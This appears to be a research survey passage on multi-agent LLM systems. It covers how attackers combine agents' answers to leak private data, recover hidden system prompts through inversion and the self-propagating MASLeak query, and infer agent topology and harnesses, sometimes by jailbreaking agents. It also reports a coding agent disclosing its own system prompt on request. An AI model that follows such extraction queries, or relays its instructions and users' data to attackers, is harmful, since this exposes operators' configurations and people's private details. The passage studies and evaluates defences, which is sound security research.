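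Two other defences use votes. In self-voting, one agent judges the same question several times and refuses to answer if any judgment is to block. In the collaborative defence, the agents share their records of what the asker has asked and learned, and each agent votes, with a single vote to block being enough.

In the table, the first number is the percentage of attacks that failed and the second is the percentage of benign requests that succeeded.

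| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List of combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| List and earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Reasoning about intent | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

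Reasoning about intent stops most attacks, but it loses about 12 of every 100 benign answers with Qwen and 13 with Gemini. Collaborative voting loses no benign answers compared with having no defence, but it lets through 10% to 14% of attacks. On Qwen and Gemini, it has the best average of the two rates. (The paper prints a higher average for self-voting on Qwen, 78.7%, but the two rates it reports average 77.3%, below the 78.4% for collaborative voting.) On GPT-5, the list with earlier questions does about as well as collaborative voting and needs no extra votes. With 119 scenarios, the sampling error on a rate near 70% is about four points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

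A stricter measure is the share of pairs in which the benign request succeeds and the attack fails. The best result is 61.8%, for Gemini with collaborative voting, compared with 20.5% for Gemini with no defence. In the remaining 38.2% of pairs, even the best defence leaked the fact or left the benign request unanswered.

These defences may do worse in practice than in the tests, where the agents know in advance which combinations of answers are dangerous. A real pharmacy couldn't list them all. The attacker in the tests also follows a fixed plan. A more flexible attacker could reword a question after a refusal, or ask for names from one account and purchases from another so that neither account's record looks suspicious.

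Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, the only mechanism in their survey that covers both composition and inference over a session. Software outside the model attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels as agents combine data, and blocks transfers that would break a label's rules. A name joined to a purchase could carry a stricter label than either alone. But the pharmacy's attacker joins the answers outside the system, so the software would also have to record what each asker had already received. Lahjouji and Colaco say the approach is still emerging for agents. They also note that nobody can yet combine the protections on separate steps, such as a database query and a message to another agent, into one guarantee for the whole task.

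### Does it happen when nobody arranges it?

Because Patil and colleagues built their scenarios so that joining the tables would work, their results can't show how common such opportunities are. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, looked for them in 485 scenarios from a public benchmark of corporate, financial, healthcare and legal tasks. They tracked one private value in each scenario and ran the tasks with two to ten agents.

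One study checked every pair of agents in which neither appeared to have the private value, to see whether their combined views revealed it. A model flagged 503 of the 172,949 pairs as possible reconstructions, and a manual audit rejected them all. Of those, 443 contained no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one agent already had it word for word. Combining two channels, such as messages and shared memory, also produced no confirmed reconstructions in 3,195 pairs.

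This result is less conclusive than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs all come from the same 485 scenarios and aren't independent. If each scenario is counted once, zero cases in 485 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Tracking a single value may also leave few complementary pieces for an attacker to join. Still, the result suggests that composition is rare when nobody has split a fact between agents. A company whose departments each hold part of a customer's record is closer to the scenarios of Patil and colleagues.

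Direct disclosure was much more common. In 61% to 63% of the scenarios, the private value appeared in at least one place where it shouldn't have. Ogundoyin and Ikram also counted how often the value reached an agent outside the original two-agent system. With no attacker present, this happened in 35% of scenarios when six workers reported to one coordinator, in 44% to 46% when every agent could message every other, and in 50% when seven agents formed a hierarchy.

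The paper's defence, RECONS, checks which agent is about to receive a private value and disguises or removes the value if that agent isn't entitled to it. It lowered the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of the authorised disclosures. Removing every private value the detector found lowered the unauthorised rate to about the same level, 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the authorised disclosures. Nearly all of the leaks that remained under RECONS were values the detector had missed. RECONS checks one value and one recipient at a time, so it wouldn't stop someone who is entitled to see both of the pharmacy's tables from combining them.

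### How far does a private detail travel?

If agents mostly leak by repeating things, it matters which agents receive their messages. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Topology Matters* with a test called Multi-Agent Memory Attack (MAMA). They give one agent, the target, an invented document such as an adoption certificate, with a child's name, date of birth, country and identification number. All the agents then work on a general question that can be answered without the private details, such as what the identification number on an adoption certificate is for. One agent, the attacker, asks for those details as if the task needed them.

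In each round, every agent reads its neighbours' latest responses and its own response and memory, then writes a new response. After at most ten rounds, Liu and colleagues check the attacker's final message for the private details, which total 104 across 25 tasks. They count a detail as leaked if it appears word for word or a judge model can infer it from the message. MAMA tests how much one agent can collect from another through conversation. It doesn't test composition, because the target holds the whole document.

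These are the average leakage rates for six agents, over different positions of the target and attacker:

| Topology | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star whose outer agents also form a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
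| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

With Llama, the fully linked system leaks about twice as much as the chain. The pattern is weaker with DeepSeek and nearly disappears with GPT-4o-mini, where the tree leaks most. Liu and colleagues write that the broad pattern still largely holds for the two GPT models, but most of those differences are small enough to be due to chance. The model affects leakage more than the topology does, since the least leaky arrangement with Llama leaks far more than the leakiest with GPT-4o.

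Distance has a clearer effect. Averaging the published results for Llama agents in a chain of six gives these rates:

| Steps from target to attacker | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Leakage roughly halves with each step, as expected if each intermediate agent passes on only some of what it receives. Direct neighbours in the chain leak about as much as agents in the fully linked system (25.0% against 25.3%), so topology seems to matter mainly because it determines how many steps separate the attacker from the target. The star fits this too, with leakage of 26% to 31% between the hub and an outer agent but only 12.8% between two outer agents. Linking neighbouring outer agents directly raised it to 25.3%. Arranging a clinic's agents in a chain would therefore give little protection if the attacker controlled the agent next to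 the one that holds the records.

Some of the variation is noise. All positions in the fully linked system are equivalent, yet the rates published for three of them range from 22.4% to 27.6%. The three leakiest topologies for Llama differ from one another by less than that.

Leakage rose quickly for two or three rounds and then levelled off. Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that 62% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns of tasks that ran for up to 20. In the same tasks, requests to confirm something led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other turns. An attacker may therefore gain more by asking for confirmation than by prolonging the conversation.

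Llama agents leaked dates, times and places most readily, names much less, and regulated identifiers such as social security and credit card numbers almost never. But a date of birth and a place can still identify someone when an attacker joins them to other records.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in a film recommender where 100 user agents exchange messages with agents that represent films. They planted 13 invented personal details in users' memories and varied how many film agents each user agent contacted per turn. Leakage grew faster with more contacts, but it ended at nearly the same level with two contacts per turn as with three, and well above the level with one. The effect of extra connections may therefore level off fairly quickly.

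Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical systems, but Ogundoyin and Ikram found that private data spread to new agents most in a hierarchy. MAMA measures how much reaches one chosen attacker, who may be several steps away in a tree, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram count a leak if the value reaches any added agent, and a hierarchy has intermediate coordinators that relay messages. A sparse topology can therefore protect a secret from a distant attacker, but it doesn't reliably keep it from everyone unauthorized to see it. Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that the choice of software framework alone changed leakage by a factor of about 150.

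### Limits for a chain of agents

The formal limit that Lahjouji and Colaco cite for chains of agents comes from Asif and Amiri, whose result for identical agents allows leakage to grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The general version lets the agents differ. Suppose agent *i*'s output reveals at most *b_i* bits about that agent's own secret, and write *L_N* for what the last of *N* agents reveals about all the secrets together. Then

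$$L_N\le 2^{N-1}b_1+2^{N-2}b_2+\dots+2b_{N-1}+b_N$$

In a chain of five, the first agent's leakage counts 16 times and the last agent's only once. Asif and Amiri conclude that a system should protect its earliest agents most. But the tighter limit for identical agents, which adds up what each agent leaks, also holds when the agents differ.

Suppose the first agent leaks at most 0.4 bits and the other four at most 0.1 bits each. The published limit is 7.9 bits, while the simple sum is 0.8 bits. In the sum, a bit leaked by the first agent counts the same as a bit leaked by the last. The theorem therefore doesn't support the advice to protect early agents, though the advice may still be right, since Asif and Amiri also report an experiment in its favour.

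Their measurements don't test the theorem either. The measured leakage, which roughly doubled from two agents to five, is the average amount each agent's output reveals about its own secret. The theorem takes those amounts as given and sets an upper limit on how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The experiments suggest a separate problem, that individual agents leak more in longer chains.

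Asif and Amiri's defence reduces that individual leakage by penalising it during training. For five LLaMA-7B agents answering medical exam questions, it cut average leakage from 1.05 to 0.14. An adversary failed to infer an agent's secret in 70% of attempts, up from 21%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 87% to 81%. The adversary's failure rate is better evidence than the leakage estimate, which can miss some leakage. The secrets were things like numerical representations of private prompts and routing information, so the result may not apply to facts about patients.

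Neither limit would protect the pharmacy's customers, because both apply to an attacker who sees one final output and to secrets held by a single agent. The fact that John bought the monitor is in neither agent's table, so each agent could stay within a limit of zero bits about it while their combined answers still reveal it.

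## Can the agents' hidden instructions be recovered from their answers?

An attacker can often recover the agents' hidden instructions, at least from systems whose agents pass messages along fixed links without shortening or checking those messages. An attacker can infer roughly what a single model's system prompt contains by pooling many ordinary answers, although answers beyond the first few dozen add little. In a chain of agents, the attacker sees only the last agent's answer, which may contain little trace of the others' instructions. MASLeak, the main attack on such systems, therefore gets the agents to write their instructions into the messages they pass on. It also pools answers to several queries, mainly to filter out invented content.

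### Inferring one model's prompt

Language-model inversion means inferring a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. Despite the name, it is a form of prompt extraction, because the secret text is in the model's context, not its training data. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced a method that needs only the text of ordinary answers. The researchers collected 64 answers to each of 30,000 known prompts and trained a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct each prompt from its answers. To recover a hidden prompt, the attacker collects answers from the target and gives them to the inverter. The queries look like any other customer's, so a filter for suspicious requests doesn't help.

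More answers help because each one may depend on a different part of the prompt. Suppose the clinic's system prompt tells the model to follow British guidelines and to refer all children to a specialist. An answer about an adult's blood pressure could reveal the first rule but not the second. The inverter encodes each answer separately and uses the encodings together to reconstruct the prompt. Comparing each word with every word in all 64 answers, instead of only the words in its own answer, would take up to 64 times as much memory, and in a test it improved the inverter only slightly.

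Zhang and colleagues first tried to recover users' prompts to Llama 2 Chat, a small open model from Meta. The inverter recovered 21.1% of them exactly. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100, was 56.8. Using 256 answers instead of 64 raised the score only to 57.7. One possible reason is that the inverter had trained on 64 answers per prompt and couldn't make good use of more. Another is that some instructions never affect the answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, which switches it to a second role. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword could collect any number of answers without learning about that role.

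Varied answers seem more useful to an attacker than similar ones. When the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 1.5 to 1, the BLEU score fell from 56.9 to 45.0 with the same number of answers. Part of the drop may have occurred because the inverter had trained on answers at the higher temperature. For an attacker with a single answer, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*: raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 reduced their attack's score from 35.4 to 30.1. A provider that makes its model's answers more random may therefore hinder an attacker who sees one answer but help one who can collect many, much as added noise sometimes helped the attacker in PATE.

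Ye and colleagues' attack also needs less training data, because it reuses the target model to write the prompt and trains only the part that reads the answers. They reason that a model that has learned to turn prompts into answers already contains much of what is needed to do the reverse. The attack matched the earlier inverter with 20–30% of the training data. With equal data, it scored 4.77 BLEU points higher on average, with gains of 6.4 points on users' prompts and 3.1 on system prompts. But the attacker needs white-box access to the target model, which is realistic when a service runs on an open model and impossible for an ordinary customer of a closed one. Some prompts also can't be told apart by their outputs. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2".

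Answers that include probabilities reveal more than text alone. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) give the inverter the model's probabilities for possible next tokens at each step of an answer. They recovered 24.3% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly with one step and 47.0% with 32 steps. Giving the 32-step inverter 64 steps raised this to 51.1%. On a set of coding prompts, their method recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the inverter of Zhang and colleagues, but they also trained on far more prompts. The method recovered fewer prompts from the newer Llama 3 (32.6%) than from Llama 2 Chat in the same setting (45.4%). The attack fails if a service returns only text and offers no way to work out the probabilities.

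### Rough meaning and exact wording

System prompts are longer than most users' prompts, and inverters recover their general meaning much better than their wording. Ye and colleagues used eight answers per prompt and recovered only two of 500 system prompts exactly, but GPT-4o rated 94.2% of the recovered prompts as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the originals. Such a recovered prompt may be enough to imitate a simple app, but not to learn a specific threshold or safety rule.

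Even these results come from artificial prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote them all from the same request, so an inverter trained on thousands of them can learn their shared style. When Zhang and colleagues tested their inverter on prompts from real custom versions of ChatGPT, its BLEU score was 6.4, compared with 36.8 on the artificial ones. They emphasise a different measure, which compares numerical representations of the meaning of the recovered and original prompts. The inverter still scored 89.9 out of 100 on this measure for the real prompts. But Nazir and colleagues dropped the measure because nearly everything scores highly on it. In the tests on users' prompts, a set of direct requests to reveal the prompt averaged 85.8 without recovering any prompt exactly.

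*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same inverter on 150 system prompts, some over 4,000 tokens long. The inverter recovered 0.34% of the important terms and had a BLEU score of 0.19. These scores are low partly because the original inverter writes about 200 tokens however long the prompt is. In a separate test with an older attack, extraction was harder when the service showed only its final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls.

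Li and colleagues also show that word overlap can be misleading. Their example is a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to *refuse* to do this scores 59 on BLEU, while a reworded version that keeps the meaning scores under 3.

### Why a chain of agents is harder

Suppose an attacker wants the instructions of the clinic's pharmacy agent but can write only to the intake agent and read only the writing agent's reply. The pharmacy agent's instructions affect that reply only through the message the pharmacy agent sends to the writing agent. The writing agent may keep just one sentence of that message, about drug interactions. By the data processing inequality, the reply can't reveal more about the instructions than the message did. The attacker also can't ask the pharmacy agent directly, because the request has to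 get past the intake agent first.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MASLeak*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference, set out the problem formally. Each agent *i* has a system prompt *p_i*, task instructions *t_i* and tools *T_i*. If the user sends the query *q*, the first agent's output and the later agents' outputs are

$$r_1=f_1(p_1,t_1,T_1,q),\qquad r_i=f_i\big(p_i,t_i,T_i,\{r_j: j\to i\}\big)$$

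where *j* → *i* means that agent *j* sends messages to agent *i*. The attacker sees only the last output, *r_n*, and wants five things: the system prompts, the task instructions, the tools, the number of agents and the topology. Writing these as ω₁ to ω₅, the attacker's aim is

$$\max_{Q,\Phi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{Sim}_j\big(\omega_j,\Phi_j(R)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |Q|\le B$$

Here *Q* is the set of queries, *R* is the set of final outputs they produce, and Φ is the attacker's method for reconstructing the secrets from those outputs. Sim measures how close each reconstruction is to the actual secret. *B* is the query budget, which counts queries to the whole system, so one query to a system of six agents counts once even though it runs all six.

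### How MASLeak works

MASLeak's query, which Wang and colleagues compare to a computer worm, has three parts. One part elicits an agent's configuration. Another gets the agent to pass the query to the next agent. The third provides a format for the collected material that suits the system's subject, so that later agents don't drop the material as irrelevant. The attacker needs to know only what the system is for, which its public description usually explains.

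An extraction succeeds only if the query reaches the target agent, the agent discloses its configuration, and the material survives to the final output:

$$P(\text{extract})=P(\text{reach})\times P(\text{leak}\mid\text{reach})\times P(\text{keep}\mid\text{reach, leak})$$

In a chain of *n* agents, the agents before the target must pass on the query, the target must answer it, and the agents after the target must keep the answer. If each does its part with probability *s*, the attack succeeds with probability *sⁿ*, whichever agent is the target. With *s* = 0.95, this is 86% for three agents and 74% for six. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the attack also became less successful as the number of agents increased from three to six.

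To reconstruct the secrets, the attacker sends several different queries and keeps the content that recurs in the answers. This comparison guards against hallucination, since an agent may report a tool it doesn't have. The attacker then counts the distinct agent names, matches tool descriptions to a list of known tools, and works out the topology from each agent's report of who sent it messages. Wang and colleagues credit the comparison for the high quality of their successful extractions, but they don't report results without it. It can't catch a made-up detail that appears in every answer, which is a real possibility when the same model produces all of them.

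### What the attack recovered

Wang and colleagues generated 810 test systems for 30 tasks in software, finance and medicine. Each had three to six agents, arranged in one of five topologies. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| What the attacker recovered | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, similar meaning | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
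| System prompts, full text | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Task instructions, similar meaning | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Task instructions, full text | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tools | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Number of agents | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Topology | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average of all seven | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline figures are average success rates of 87% for system prompts and task instructions and 92% for architecture "in most cases". The 87% matches the average similarity score for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models. Across all four, the average similarity score is 79%, and the attack recovered the full text about 64% of the time. This is still far more exact than any of the inverters' results on system prompts, because the agents copy out their instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to infer them.

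The attack tends either to work very well or to fail completely. When it succeeded against GPT-4o, the system prompts it recovered had an average similarity of 0.991 to the originals. If failures score zero, the overall average of 0.853 implies a success rate of about 86%. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 74% for system prompts but only 35% for tools. Most of GPT-4o's failures were refusals, while weaker models tended to lose the material before it reached the final output.

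Successful extraction took 8.7 queries on average and usually less than 11 seconds, so an attacker has little need for extra accounts. Wang and colleagues compared MASLeak with four prompt-extraction methods designed for single models, which they modified to spread between agents. MASLeak averaged 0.743, while none of the four averaged more than 0.091. A model that guessed the configuration from the task description alone averaged 0.182, also far below MASLeak.

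The topology score needs more caution. It divides the number of changes needed to turn the recovered graph into the real one by the largest possible number of changes, then subtracts the result from 1. MASLeak starts by assuming that the agents form a chain, then adds any links they report. In a fully linked system of four agents, a plain chain misses three links. If the largest possible number of changes means deleting one graph and building the other from scratch, it is 17, so the chain scores 0.82. Three of the four models scored between 0.81 and 0.84 on fully linked systems. These scores may therefore show little more than that the attacker found all the agents and put them in order.

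Among GPT-4o systems, chains were the most exposed, with an average score of 0.92, followed by fully linked systems at 0.89. Trees and random graphs both scored about 0.70. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse for private details, which leaked least in chains because they faded with each step. MASLeak gets every agent to repeat everything, and in a chain the material has a single path to the output.

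Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the systems from the stolen configurations. The copies' outputs were 93% similar to the originals', and GPT-5 rated the two about equally. For example, it gave the original GPT-4o systems 3.94 out of 5 and the copies 3.82. But they didn't compare the copies with systems built from the task description alone. If the quality of the outputs comes mostly from the underlying model, those systems might score nearly as well, and the stolen instructions would contribute less than the comparison suggests.

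### Tests on CrewAI and Coze

The attack averaged 79.2% on ten example applications from CrewAI, a framework for building agent systems, and 81.4% on ten applications hosted on Coze, a commercial platform. On CrewAI, it scored 95.9% on a tool that designs web pages but 22.7% on one that writes screenplays. On Coze, it recovered a financial planner perfectly but scored 47.2% on a program that logs medical symptoms.

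These tests are more realistic than those on the 810 generated systems, but none targeted another company's secret product. CrewAI publishes its examples' configurations. Coze hides its applications' configurations, and the researchers avoided attacking other people's applications for ethical reasons, so they recruited experts to build new ones modelled on popular applications. Popular Coze applications typically arrange their agents in a chain, and the experts' versions did too. Since MASLeak assumes a chain, its nearly perfect topology scores on Coze are weak evidence that it could map a more complicated system.

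### Where it is weaker

MASLeak applies only to systems with a fixed topology. Wang and colleagues exclude systems in which a central manager decides at run time which agent works next, though the threat model in their 2025 preprint, *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did not yet contain this exclusion. The exclusion matters because the attack combines answers to several queries, and a manager might send each query to different agents. *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that structure created at run time is much harder to extract. However, a manager's own instructions can still be exposed. In *Just Ask* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its own system prompt when asked for that prompt and those of its helper agents.

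The attack also covers only publicly available tools, since an attacker can't rebuild a private tool from its description. The test systems used 21 common tools. If a clinic's pharmacy agent searches a private drug database, the attacker would get the agent's instructions but not the database.

Shortening or checking messages between agents makes the attack less effective. When the system summarised long messages, the similarity score fell from 0.82 to 0.49 for task instructions but only from 0.76 to 0.66 for system prompts. Removing messages that didn't fit the expected content had about the same effect. Wang and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to either defence, so an attacker who knew about the defences might do better. Both defences could discard information that the next agent needs, such as a patient's allergy.

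All four models in the main tests date from 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, and GPT-4o did leak more than GPT-4o-mini. But later models may also refuse more reliably. Qwen3, a 2025 model, averaged 0.79, so the problem persisted in at least one newer model, although this is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

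### Defences

Wang and colleagues tested three defences that add text to an agent's prompt. The first warns the agent that users may try to change its instructions, the second repeats the task after the user's input, and the third puts markers around the input so that the agent treats it as data. These are the attack's average scores:

| Defence | On every agent | On the first agent only |
|---|---|---|
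| None | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Warning | 0.454 | 0.640 |
| Repeated task | 0.481 | 0.651 |
| Markers | 0.498 | 0.682 |

Each protected agent seems to weaken the attack slightly. A warning on the first agent left the attacker with 86% of the original score. Four such warnings would leave 55% if their effects were independent, and warnings on every agent left 61%. Long chains may therefore gain more from these defences than short ones, but the attack still does far better than guessing even when every agent is protected.

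Detection didn't work much better. One method prompts an agent to repeat a known phrase and raises an alarm if the agent doesn't, since a hijacked agent is expected to ignore the request. It caught 26.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of normal messages. Another method looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Given one attack and one normal message, it ranks the attack as more suspicious 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

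Protecting every agent also made responses take 2.1 times as long, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such defences reduced ordinary performance by more than 20%. They didn't test a simpler check on the final output. The developer already has every agent's instructions, so software could compare each reply with them and block any reply that contains a long match. This would probably stop the word-for-word copying that makes MASLeak so accurate, but not paraphrases. It also wouldn't stop an inverter, which works from ordinary answers. Hiding the topology is a separate problem. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for it, though one designed against a different attack.

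### A replication in recommender agents

Hu and colleagues also tried MASLeak on their film recommender, again varying the number of contacts per turn from one to three. As with the planted personal details, more contacts sped up extraction at first, but this time the final level of extraction was highest with two contacts, not three. Increasing the overlap between users' film choices had a negligible effect. The researchers conclude that extra connections add little once the attack has reached enough agents.

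This fits how the attack works, since a second route to an agent adds little if the first already reveals its instructions. But the difference between two and three contacts may not be real. Hu and colleagues used one dataset and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant over repeated runs. Changing the number of contacts also changed the agents' task, from liking or disliking one film to ranking two or three.

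The replication is also easier for the attacker than the original in two ways. First, the attacker controls a quarter of the agents in the main experiments, whereas MASLeak's attacker only sends queries from outside. Second, the recommender's agents normally rewrite their memories after each interaction, and Hu and colleagues relaxed the instructions for this step so that the collected material would survive. Under the normal instructions, rewriting might have weakened the attack, as summarising did in the original tests.

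## Can an outsider infer how the agents are connected and run?

An outsider can often infer some of the links between agents and roughly how a system organises its work. But the three main attacks all need more than ordinary answers. CIA first gets the system to reveal what each agent wrote, WebWeaver controls one of the agents, and *Agent Harness Distillation* runs the agent software on the attacker's own machine. An outsider with only ordinary answers can at best build a system that behaves somewhat like the original.

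### Why the design is valuable

The agents' topology, meaning which agents send messages to which, affects how well they perform and how much they cost to run. Jiang, Li and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* that a fixed topology may waste tokens on simple problems and hold the agents back on complex ones. Several methods therefore generate a topology for each task. A competitor who steals a topology avoids that work, and an attacker can use it to choose which agents to target, such as one that collects all the others' output. Liu and colleagues found that the topology also affects how far private details travel.

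The harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and helper agents. Fortune (2026) reports that at least some of Claude Code's capabilities come from its harness rather than the underlying model. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness's source code, roughly 512,000 lines according to TechSpot. None of the attacks described below has recovered anything as complete as that code.

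### How similar outputs reveal a link

Suppose the clinic arranges three agents in a chain, so that the intake agent sends messages to the pharmacy agent, which sends messages to the writing agent. Each agent reuses facts and wording from the message it receives, so neighbouring agents' outputs resemble each other. The intake and writing agents' outputs also resemble each other, but only because the pharmacy agent passes material along.

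Say the correlation between neighbours' outputs is 0.8. If the intake agent affects the writing agent only through the pharmacy agent, the correlation between the first and third is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in a simple linear model. A rule that reports a link whenever the correlation exceeds 0.5 would wrongly connect them. The standard remedy is a partial correlation, which measures what the first and third agents share once the second is held fixed:

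$$r_{13\cdot 2}=\frac{r_{13}-r_{12}r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}$$

The value here is zero, so there is no sign of a direct link. Real outputs are harder to interpret because all three agents discuss the same patient and may run on the same model. Their outputs would be similar even if no agent read another's messages.

### CIA: comparing the agents' outputs

*CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Communication Inference Attack for someone who can only send queries and read the final answer. Like MASLeak, the attack uses a query that makes the agents pass material along to the final answer, here what each agent wrote. It recovered 87–96% of the agents' outputs nearly word for word and barely affected how many tasks the system solved. A provider should be able to spot a reply containing every agent's working fairly easily, although Wu and colleagues call the attack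 indistinguishable from ordinary use.

The attack then turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two small networks learn to split this list into a part that all the agents share and a part specific to that agent. GPT-5 also reads the outputs and picks the few links it is most confident about (three worked best), which serve as imperfect training labels. Writing *z_i* for the specific part of agent *i*'s output, the attack reports a link from *i* to *j* if

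$$\mathrm{Sim}(z_i,z_j)\ge 0.5\quad\text{and}\quad i \text{ comes before } j$$

This rule has no equivalent of the partial correlation. The query does tell each agent to review its predecessor's output, which should make direct links stand out. Removing shared content may also remove facts passed down the whole chain. But Wu and colleagues don't measure how often CIA mistakes an indirect link for a direct one.

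CIA was tested on topologies from three automatic design methods (G-Designer, AGP and ARG-Designer) and four task sets. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing scores 0.5. CIA averaged 0.87 over the twelve combinations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked to infer the links themselves, averaged 0.61 and 0.62. CIA's score fell to 0.56 without the step that removes shared content, and to 0.80 without GPT-5's labels.

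The highest score, 0.99, is less impressive because those systems had nearly every possible link. They averaged 3.07 agents and 3.14 links, and three agents working in order can have at most three links. An attacker who knew the order could guess that every earlier agent writes to every later one. Judging by the published averages, this guess would have an F1 score of about 0.99 on those systems, compared with 0.83 for CIA. F1 is high only if the attacker finds most of the real links and reports few false ones. The guess would also beat CIA on F1 in seven of the eight combinations where the number of agents was fixed.

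The exception is a set of seven-agent systems with only 43% of the possible links. There CIA scored 0.78 and the guess would score 0.60, which is the paper's best evidence that similarity between outputs reveals links. Later tests on sparser systems support this. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a best-case version of CIA on the messages from chains, trees and stars, and its F1 score was above 0.87.

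### WebWeaver: listening from inside

*WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls one agent, which can be any agent in the system. This is a much stronger assumption than query access, because that agent receives messages that customers never see. The attacker also knows which agents take part and has labelled conversations from a separate system of its own. The paper gives the example of universities that each contribute an agent to joint research. One university could learn how its partners' agents write in one project and recognise them in another.

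The attacker trains a classifier on the labelled conversations to identify a message's sender from its content and style. Its F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.98 on four sets of tasks. In each test, all the agents ran on the same model, so the classifier must have relied mainly on their different roles. It would probably do worse if several agents had the same role.

An attacker who can identify the sender of each message won't mistake indirect links for direct ones among its own neighbours. For example, an attacker who controlled the clinic's writing agent would recognise the pharmacy agent as the sender and wouldn't report a link from the intake agent. The active version of WebWeaver maps the rest of the graph by getting neighbouring agents to forward their message histories, using a jailbreak if they refuse. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.87 to 1.00.

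The passive version only observes messages and fills in the missing links with a diffusion model, a generative model trained here on complete topologies from other systems. Its F1 score was 0.79 to 0.82. The messages reveal who the attacker's neighbours are, but the model infers the links between distant agents from patterns in other graphs. It isn't clear how much better this is than always guessing a typical graph.

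The active version still worked well when Xiong and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 20. They didn't test either version on a real collaboration, partly because of concerns about consent and privacy.

### Recovering the harness

*Agent Harness Distillation* targets systems that reorganise their work for each task. The attacker runs the agent locally and chooses the underlying model, but sees only the responses, because the paper assumes that the provider encrypts or otherwise protects the internal logs. That assumption is partly realistic: OpenAI's Codex, for example, already encrypts the tasks that its main agent delegates to helpers.

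The attacker adds a probe to a task, which asks the agent to describe how it did the work. The probe also encourages the agent to use extra tools and helpers, so that there is more to describe. This creates two sources of error. Let *h_x* be the harness that the agent would normally set up for task *x*, *h_x′* the one it sets up when the probe is present, and *ĥ* the attacker's reconstruction. With *D* measuring the difference between two harnesses, the total error is

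$$\epsilon=\underbrace{D(h_x,h_{x'})}_{\text{disturbance by the probe}}+\underbrace{D(h_{x'},\hat h)}_{\text{error in recovery}}$$

For example, an agent might normally use two helpers but add a third to deal with the probe. An attacker who recovers all three correctly makes no recovery error and is still wrong about the normal harness. (Strictly, the sum is an upper limit on the attacker's overall error, because the two errors can partly cancel.)

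The attacker pools the responses by first keeping whatever most runs of the same task have in common, then keeping features that recur across tasks. Neither this paper nor the one on MASLeak tests how much this pooling helps.

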